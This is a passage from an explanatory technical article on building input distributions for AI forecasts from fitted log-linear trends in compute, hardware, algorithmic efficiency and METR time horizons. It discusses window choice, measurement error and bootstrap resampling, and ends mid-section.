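# Turning historical trend estimates into input distributions for AI forecasts

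## What a fitted trend supplies to a forecast

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence depend on a few growth rates, such as how fast developers increase the computing power used for new models, or how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Forecasters commonly estimate future rates from past data by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time. The fit gives a slope, which is the growth rate, and a margin of error for it. The forecaster turns these into a probability distribution, and a simulation of the future samples growth rates from that distribution.

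The practice grew out of cruder extrapolations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report added a projection of algorithmic progress and got a median of 2050. Forecasts from models of this family depend heavily on their inputs. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, analysts who used newer trend data in these models got central estimates around 2030 instead of 2040.

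An *input distribution* is the probability distribution from which a forecasting model draws values for one uncertain quantity. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks one value at random from each input distribution, runs the model with those values and records the result. It repeats this, usually many thousands of times, and the recorded results form a distribution for the output.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published a compact example in 2023. In its model, transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives once the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds an estimated requirement. Each run samples growth rates for spending and algorithmic progress, limits on both, and a requirement, then projects the adjusted computing power year by year. The probability of arrival by a given year is the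 percentage of runs that have passed the requirement by then. The default inputs gave 57% for 2030, which Epoch presented as the output of an extrapolation, not as its considered view. The algorithmic growth rate first came from a poll of Epoch's researchers. In July 2023, Epoch replaced it with a rate that two researchers had estimated from the history of computer vision, without changing how the simulation ran.

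### The line and its slope

The usual model is log-linear:

log C(t) = a + g t

Here C(t) is the quantity at time t (in years), a sets the level at time zero, and g is the slope. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on this scale. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the a and g that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

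With base-ten logarithms, the slope g is in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power g, and the doubling time is (log 2)/g, or about 0.301/g years. A slope of 0.5 OOM a year means growth of about 3.2x a year and a doubling every 0.6 years (about 7 months). Some authors use natural logarithms, in which case the same growth has a slope of 1.15 and the doubling time is 0.693/g.

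### Four series that forecasters use

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final training run, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used for earlier experiments.

*Hardware price-performance* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, tracks it as the average computing power per dollar spent on AI chips each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars.

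*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much less compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. Researchers have to infer it by comparing models from different dates. In one of its checks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of similar capability and identifies those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group. Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain gives *effective compute*. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), from OpenAI, estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that it now grows about 10x a year. Growth in physical compute already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so a forecasting model that multiplies training compute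 by price-performance counts the same gain twice.

An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each model on a suite of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and regressed its logarithm on the release dates of frontier models. It found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. With the revised task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), growth since 2023 looks faster.

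| Series | Yearly factor | OOM per year | Doubling time | Published interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 4x–6x a year (90%) | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 | 1.7 years | none on the dashboard | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 0.43 | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | Ho and colleagues (2024) |
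| Time horizon at 50% success since 2023 | 6.9x | 0.84 | 131 days | 107–161 days (95%) | METR |

### From the slope to an input distribution

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a recent example of the whole procedure. The paper is about whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without added hardware or staff. One of its six inputs is the growth rate of the time horizon, which Tadepalli takes from METR's post-2023 trend. The doubling time of 131 days converts to a slope of 1.93 in natural logarithms per year. The interval of 107 to 161 days converts to slopes of 1.57 to 2.36, with the order of the endpoints reversed because a longer doubling time means slower growth.

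The converted interval extends 0.43 above the central value and 0.36 below it. As ratios, the two sides are almost equal, at about 1.22 each, which suits a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). In the simulation, Tadepalli uses a log-normal with a median of 1.93 and a spread that matches METR's interval, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.10. The conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration hold in 49% of 200,000 draws of all six inputs. Tadepalli warns that this share "is not the probability" of such an acceleration, because the input distributions span the published evidence and most of that evidence comes from past AI development.

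### The layers of uncertainty

An extrapolation can miss because the data contain errors, the slope estimated from the sample differs somewhat from the true one, single observations scatter around the line, a straight line is the wrong shape, or the process behind the data changes. Forecasting statisticians give similar lists. Rob Hyndman's post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of error, and *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five and notes that a confidence interval usually covers only one of them, the error in the estimated parameters.

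AI data contain considerable measurement error. When Epoch compiled its 2022 dataset, it often assumed that processors had run at 10% of their capacity, and where a paper did not name the chip, it often guessed from the year of publication. If such a guess is wrong by the same factor for every model, a shifts but g does not change. Errors that drift over time are worse because they change the slope of the fitted line. METR's revision of its task suite lowered the time horizons of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

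Sampling error in the slope is what the *standard error* expresses. For a least-squares line with independent scatter it is

SE(g) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line, tᵢ is the date of each observation and t̄ is the average date. Many points over a long span make it small. The effect is easy to see in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*. Notable models from 2010 to May 2024 give growth of 4.1x a year with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. The models since February 2022 alone give a similar rate, 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Data errors enter the standard error only so far as they look like random scatter.

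Published intervals differ in what they measure. METR gets its interval by bootstrap, refitting the trend to many datasets made by resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping the list of models fixed. The interval around 131 days therefore mainly reflects how much the slope depends on which tasks METR happened to use.

Individual models fall above or below the trend even when the slope is exactly right. Epoch's line, which starts from GPT-3 and grows 4x a year, reaches 1e25 operations in March 2023. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was released that month, is 2e25. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, so it includes this scatter as well as the error in the slope, while a simulation that draws only slopes omits the scatter.

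The standard error is also calculated on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Its other reason is that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. This second reason is a bigger problem for anyone who extrapolates far.

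The last layer is a change in the process itself, which would appear in later data as a trend break, a lasting shift in growth rate or level. There are specific reasons to expect one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a log scale, to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, so efficiency may have risen steadily because compute did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly models the time horizon as a function of compute. If these accounts are right, both slopes hold only while developers keep scaling at the old pace. The standard error doesn't include this risk, because a regression on the data to date gives the same slope and error whether or not investment collapses next year.

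The uncertainty that a fitted trend's interval leaves out can be large. In *Prediction Intervals*, a survey of the statistical literature, Chatfield (1998) judges that parameter error probably matters less than uncertainty about the model, though it is not trivial in samples below about 50. Many AI series are that small; METR's revised suite, for example, covers 11 models that were state of the art at release. Hyndman reports that for one common class of forecasting models, nominal 95% prediction intervals contained between 71% and 87% of later values, even though they already accounted for noise. Kwa and colleagues say their chart of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they call "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

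### The dispute over the error bars

The best argument for fitted trends is that other people can check whether they are wrong. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI used about 15 models to estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. In 2022 Epoch AI used more than 120 models and estimated a doubling time of about 6 months. A hunch about "very fast growth" would have been consistent with both datasets. The compute trend has also been fairly steady for a decade or more, and *From AGI to ASI* treats that steadiness as a reason to extrapolate the trend. Epoch recommends its estimate of 4–5x growth a year as a baseline, which forecasters should still adjust for possible bottlenecks and speed-ups.

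Critics accept the arithmetic but object that the error bars show how precisely the data determine the past slope, while a forecaster needs to know the future slope. METR's figures give this objection some support. Over 2019–2025 the time horizon doubled every 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days on the original task suite. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The two intervals do not overlap, even though both fits include the recent models. The recent pace may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. That prediction may be wrong, but resampling METR's tasks could not confirm or refute it, because it is about the causes of the trend.

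The disagreement is about how strongly a steady trend supports expecting it to continue. If a growth rate has held through several generations of chips and methods, there is some reason to expect it to hold through the next. That reason is weaker if the growth depended on something that can run out, such as investors' willingness to pay. Either way, the forecaster has to decide which past period the future will resemble, and that decision can affect the forecast more than the standard error does. Tadepalli uses the post-2023 trend because it better covers the period in which researchers have applied frontier AI to research tasks. This is a sensible reason, and it comes from outside the regression. The full series has a doubling time of 196 days, which lies nearly four standard deviations from the centre of the resulting distribution, so the simulation almost never draws it.

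## Choosing the series, the measure and the time window

A forecaster's choice of dates and data can move an estimated growth rate outside its confidence interval. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for the time horizon over three time windows, along with its revised task suite. The doubling times range from 196 days to 89 days, equivalent to growth of 3.6x to 17x a year.

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Revised suite |
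|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, no interval | 89 days, no interval |

Differences within a column come from the time window, because the tasks stay the same. On the original suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 multiplies the growth rate by 1.8. Within a row, where the window is fixed, the difference comes mostly from the revised measurements, which multiply the rate by 1.26 for the window starting in 2023 and by 1.23 for the one starting in 2024. By this calculation, the change of window accounts for about three quarters of the fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days, measured in logs.

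The split depends on the order, because the revision leaves the full-series rate at 196 days. METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised fit uses their old values, which probably keep the full-series trend line from moving much. The remeasured models have more influence on a fit that starts in 2023. That line gets steeper because the time horizon fell for GPT-4, at the start of the period, and rose for GPT-5, near the end. The comparison is also imperfect, since METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models and the two fits since 2023 use slightly different lists.

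The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval, which starts at 129, but this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Its explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the quantity being estimated has changed a little. Resampling the old tasks would not have revealed this.

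METR gives no intervals for the fits since 2024, but they would be wide. If n releases are evenly spaced over T years, the sum of squares in the standard-error formula is about nT²/12. Halving the window halves n and quarters T², so the standard error grows by a factor of about 2.8. The fastest rates in the table are therefore the least certain, and anyone who uses the 89-day figure has to estimate its margin of error themselves.

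### Choices inside the measurement

Each time horizon is itself the output of a fitted curve. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on choices like this one. It had just corrected a mistake: the fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. This raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it also made the trend too steep. The correction cut recent time horizons by up to 20%. The January table predates it.

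Most of the note's other checks concern Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, about 12 hours. Few tasks in the suite are long enough to constrain its curve. Oddly, when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

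The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about 3x of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within 4x. The longest length estimates in such data are likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

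Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' time horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Anthropic, which developed the model, told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect an estimate. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, often a factor of two in each direction for a single model.

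An error in the level matters for a forecast only so far as it changes the slope, and an error in the newest models' measurements changes the slope more when the window is short. Suppose the newest models' time horizons should be 30% lower, which is about half a doubling, and the oldest models' are right. METR's revised figures rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings, so the slope between those two points would fall by 8%. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 they rise from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings, and the slope would fall by 21%.

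The oldest models raise a similar problem, since the shortest tasks barely measure what they could do. A main contributor to the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, says that whether GPT-2's time horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds doesn't matter for the trend, because the slope is "pretty similar". This is mostly right. The two values are 2.6 doublings apart, and the series covers about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so the choice could change the slope of a line drawn between the endpoints by a fifth, and that of a least-squares line by less. That is much smaller than the effect of the time window, but comparable to the margin of error on the full-series rate.

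The same author is more worried about the long tasks. In the revised suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a human baseline, so if researchers systematically misjudge the length of the rest, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

### Several quantities called algorithmic efficiency

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ even more, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

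| Estimate | What falls over time | Models | Rate per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a fixed level of performance | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed capability score | Most capable models at release | 6x | 1x–50x across model families |
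| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The same | Models with the best algorithms at release | 9x | 3x–40x across model families |
| MIRI | Least training compute that has reached a given score | Models from 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%, author's forecast) |

Ho and colleagues restricted their estimate to pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. They fitted a statistical model in which algorithms improve exponentially with time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the estimate, acknowledges as a weakness that the model assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. A critic has argued that the resulting bias could be large in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as 9x slower. With updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3x a year, but the 95% interval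 widened to between 1.5x and 64x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks and models the score as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With the central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

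Most of the uncertainty is in k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of models, all from Meta, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The researchers distrust the 20x figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also got two central estimates from the same data, 6x when they defined the frontier as models that set a record for capability and 9x when they defined it as models that set a record for b.

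The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the author drew a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is 16x a year, and a mean weighted by the author's confidence in each line is nearly 60x.

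Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is reachable and can train on the output of the models that first reached it. The figures also include gains from post-training (the later stages of training), which Ho and colleagues left out.

The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* show how widely rates estimated over short windows can vary. For a score of 45, six record-setting models released over seven months in 2025 give a rate of about 30,000x a year. For a score of 50, two models released five weeks apart give 2x. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell to 44x.

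The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overestimates catch-up, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use. Both worries are reasonable, and the median looks like the safer summary of so few data points.

Progress can also be measured by the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 5x to 10x a year, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition among sellers. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 3.2x for the algorithmic part alone, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, based on openly available models at a fixed score on a science benchmark. That estimate is close to the pretraining rate, which is some evidence that both reflect the same underlying progress.

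Even a well-defined rate may hold only at one scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain over ten years, but it puts the gain at perhaps 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations. The paper puts the hardware gain from Moore's law over ten years at 32-fold, so hardware might have improved faster than algorithms for small models.

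The right figure depends on the variable in the model. The catch-up rate suits a forecast of how soon smaller developers can copy a dangerous capability. It would probably overstate progress in a forecast of frontier capability, which should instead use an estimate of how much algorithmic improvements help the largest training runs. Over five years, the difference between 3x and 16x a year compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

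### What a dollar of computing buys

The same problem appears in hardware, where the data are better. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu analysed 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives their results for all GPUs, the best-value GPUs each month, and the GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used. The last row below is from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers recent sales.

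| Chips | Number of models | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 (95%) |
| Best performance per dollar each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 (95%) |
| GPUs common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 (95%) |
| AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 24 | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 (90%) |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the rate for machine-learning GPUs was faster partly because laboratories had switched from middling chips to the best ones, which would make the chips they used improve faster than chips in general. They therefore recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the hardware itself. Such a switch would still have increased how much computing AI developers got for their money, so it matters to someone forecasting that quantity. But it can't continue once developers are already buying the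 best chips, so it should not be included in a long extrapolation.

Epoch's current series differs from the older ones in nearly every respect. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, adjusts performance for the precision of the arithmetic, and covers 12 quarters. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year on average, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Both rates are outside the interval, which describes the average over a window that contains one large change of generation. A window that started or ended a year earlier could have produced a very different average.

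Another comparison gives some support to the 1.7-year doubling time. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, launched in 2016. Over roughly nine years, that is also a doubling every 1.7 years. Two chips from one company are a small sample, but the comparison covers several generations.

### Short windows and long ones

The argument for a short window is that older data may describe a process that no longer drives progress. Epoch AI reports that its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A forecaster who expects developers to keep building reasoning models has good reason to give the recent rate more weight.

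A more recent window can also show slower growth. According to the same dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5x a year since 2024.

A long window provides more data, makes the estimate less sensitive to errors near its ends and reduces the risk of fitting noise. Someone who starts the fit where the points on a chart appear to bend upwards will usually find an acceleration, and the standard error will not account for how they chose the starting point. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a procedure that searched for the best breakpoint reported accelerations in 38% of artificial series that had none.

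*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, makes a different argument for long windows. It contends that a recent window captures only one technology, such as the GPU, whose progress follows an S-curve, while the succession of technologies since 1900 has followed a faster and accelerating path. The post's curve implies a doubling time of 0.93 years. Epoch's figure for 2023–2025 is nearly twice as long, though it measures something slightly different. Using a long window avoids relying on a single technology, but it makes the estimate of the current rate depend on the particular curve fitted to more than a century of data.

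For the time horizon, the METR author quoted above puts most trust in the long-run slope, a doubling every six to seven months, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual baselines matter little. This is a good reason to trust the measurement, but the rate may have changed since, and formal tests for breaks can only partly address whether it has.

### From several rates to one distribution

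The first step is to match the series to the variable in the forecasting model. If that variable is the compute used in the largest training run, the growth rate should come from the largest runs, not from all notable AI models. The time windows of different inputs should also match, unless the forecaster has a reason for the difference. Epoch's dashboard measures training compute from 2020 and chip performance per dollar from 2023, so combining the two mixes a long period with a short one.

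The forecaster should also define the frontier before fitting, for example as every model that set a record at release, and state how to treat models without data. METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, and the May 2026 version had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the forecaster needs a rule for those too.

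Then comes the fit, for every window that has a defensible rationale, with all the rates published. Readers can see from the list how much the answer depends on the start date. To turn it into an input distribution, the forecaster can give each window a weight and build a *mixture*: each run of the simulation first picks a window with probability equal to its weight, then draws a rate from that window's distribution. If window k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the variance of the mixture is

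Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the weighted mean. The first sum is the ordinary sampling error, and the second is the disagreement between windows.

For example, a forecaster using METR's revised suite might give a weight of one quarter to the full series, one half to the fit since 2023 and one quarter to the fit since 2024. In natural logs of the doubling time, METR's intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.08 for the full series and 0.10 for the fit since 2023. The fit since 2024 has no interval, so the forecaster assumes 0.20. The mixture is still centred near 131 days, but its standard deviation is 0.31, three times that of the fit since 2023 alone. Differences between the three fits' central estimates account for about 82% of the variance. The central 90% of draws runs from 75 to 210 days, compared with 110 to 155 for the fit since 2023 alone.

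Pooling the estimates in the usual way, by weighting each by its precision, would be a mistake here because it assumes that the three fits are independent measurements of one true rate. The fits share most of their data, and the reason for fitting several windows was the suspicion that the rate had changed. Precision weighting would also produce an interval narrower than that of any single fit. The mixture weights are a judgment, and another forecaster might defend quite different ones. Using a single window is also a judgment, since it gives that window 100% of the weight.

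## Resampling the data to get a distribution for the growth rate

Each fit in a mixture needs its own standard deviation, and the standard-error formula supplies one only when the points scatter independently around the line. The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated fitting. For n models, each with a release date and a measured value, the procedure is:

1. Draw n models at random from the list, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
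2. Fit the line to this new dataset.
3. Store the slope.
4. Repeat, usually 1,000 to 10,000 times.

The spread of the stored slopes approximates how much the estimate would vary if someone could collect the data again. The middle 95% of the slopes form a percentile interval. Each run of a simulation can pick one stored slope at random, so the simulation doesn't need the interval. In 2022, Epoch AI bootstrapped the growth of compute for a projection.

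The number of resamples matters mostly for the tails. With 100 resamples, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme slopes. If the distribution is bell-shaped, each end moves by about a quarter of a standard deviation from one run to the next. With 10,000 resamples, it moves by a tenth of that.

A quicker alternative to the bootstrap is to draw slopes from a normal distribution centred on the fitted slope, with the standard error as its standard deviation. With many independent points and even scatter, the two methods give nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is worth the extra work when the distribution of slopes is skewed, or when the growth rate is estimated in several stages, because each resample repeats every stage.

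### What to resample

The steps above resample *observations*, meaning whole pairs of date and value. This treats the release dates as random too, and it works even when the scatter varies from year to year.

A forecaster can instead resample *residuals*, the vertical distances of the points from the line. The dates stay fixed, and the new value at each date is the height of the line there plus a residual drawn from the whole set. This assumes that the scatter is about equally large at every date and that the line has the right shape. If the true path is curved, the residuals contain the curvature as well as the noise. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that resampling them in that case overstates the variance of the coefficients.

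In their basic form, both methods treat the data points as independent, which AI models often are not. A developer that releases five sizes of one model, all with the same methods, has provided something closer to one piece of evidence about progress at that date than to five. Suppose that models come in groups of m with a shared release date, and that errors within a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the slope is then larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

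1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the variance is 3 times the naive estimate, so the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the naive one. Like the formula, the naive bootstrap gives too narrow an interval, because it resamples the members of each group individually, as if they were independent.

A *clustered* bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps every member, while a *hierarchical* bootstrap draws groups and then draws members within each one. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the hierarchical version is more conservative because it includes random variation at both levels. Both assume that the groups are independent, which is doubtful if all developers read the same papers and buy the same chips.

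Errors can also be correlated over time. If chip performance per dollar is above its trend this quarter, it will probably be above it next quarter too. A *block* bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive periods, which preserves the correlation inside each block. For a trending series, the forecaster normally draws blocks of residuals and adds them to the fitted line. This assumes that errors more than one block length apart are nearly independent.

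Short series leave few blocks to draw from. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models AI innovation and the public's response to it, computes its intervals by resampling three-month blocks from a 12-month test period. Each resample therefore combines four blocks drawn from only ten possible ones. The procedure uses 1,000 resamples, but running more would not increase the number of distinct blocks.

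### A dozen points and a series of records

Frontier series are usually short. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models for 2019–2025 and only seven for 2024–2025. In a resample of 12 models, any given model has a 35% chance of not appearing. Omitting GPT-2 matters most because it is at the early end of the trend line. In about 3% of resamples, all three models from before 2023 are missing, so the slope reflects only growth from 2023 onward.

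Small samples also make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Least squares picks the line that minimizes the squared residuals, so the residuals are smaller on average than the true errors. For resampled residuals, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives the shrinkage factor as √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of points and p is the number of fitted coefficients. The factor is 0.91 for a line through 12 points. Unlike a textbook regression interval, the percentile interval also makes no allowance for estimating the scatter from few points. With normally distributed errors, these two problems together make the interval about 20% too narrow for 12 points and 36% too narrow for seven. For series this short, the textbook interval is probably the better default, provided the points are roughly independent.

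Resampling causes a further problem when the series is a frontier of record values. A model enters the series because its measured value was high, which is partly luck. If a record-setter is missing from a resample, nothing replaces it, although a runner-up would have held the record. The forecaster can resample all models, including those behind the frontier, and recompute the records each time. But a resampled record can never exceed the observed one, and it falls short whenever the best model is missing, so the resampled frontier is too low on average, particularly where no other model came close to the record. Simulating new values from a fitted distribution removes this limit but requires an assumption about the distribution's upper tail.

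### The first large estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. Only about 231 of them came with the information that the analysis required. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and let both terms shrink as algorithms improve:

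L = (A/N^α) e^(−uτ) + (B/D^β) e^(−vτ)

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), D is the size of the training dataset, and τ is the number of years since a reference date. The rates u and v describe algorithmic progress, while α and β describe the returns to scale. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(u/α) and D by e^(v/β). Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate

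g = u/α + v/β

and its doubling time is (ln 2)/g. The central coefficients (u = 0.004, α = 0.068, v = 0.036, β = 0.040) give g = 0.96 and a doubling time of 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. For the version they chose, the bootstrap gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

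The 95% intervals for u and v both include zero, so the data do not show whether algorithms improved the use of parameters or the use of data. But resamples with a high u tend to have a low v, so the combined rate is much better determined than either part. A table of coefficients would not show this correlation. A forecaster who drew u and v independently from their published standard errors, with α and β fixed, would get a 95% range for g of about −0.3 to 2.2, compared with 0.58 to 1.85 from the bootstrap. This is a good reason to store the result of each complete refit instead of simulating the coefficients separately.

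Correlation between models was a serious concern because some papers contributed many models. The paper on Meta's OPT family, for example, contributed 14. For the main estimate, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper. As a check, they restored the excluded models, estimated the correlation between models from the same paper at about 0.45, and used a clustered bootstrap with 100 resamples to get an interval. This gave a doubling time of 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

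Ho and colleagues consider this correlation not very strong and the two estimates consistent. The medians agree. But at a correlation of 0.45, 14 models from one paper would provide about as much information about the slope on release date as two independent models. The fast end of the interval also rose from growth of 6.3x a year to nearly 18x, though some of that increase may be noise because few resamples determine the tail.

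Other reasonable choices also widened the interval. Pooling the ten best versions of the model gave an estimate of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. When Ho and colleagues counted all the text a language model processed in training, including repeats, and dropped the language models for which they didn't know that amount, the estimate fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9. When they instead kept those models and assumed a single pass through the data, the estimate was 9.1 months.

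The conference version of the paper, which Ho and colleagues published later in 2024, still gives a doubling time of about 8 months, but its 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. A forecaster who copied the earlier 95% interval would be using a much narrower distribution than the researchers later supported.

### Why the draws should stay slopes

A doubling time is a constant divided by the slope, so equal steps in the slope become unequal steps in the doubling time:

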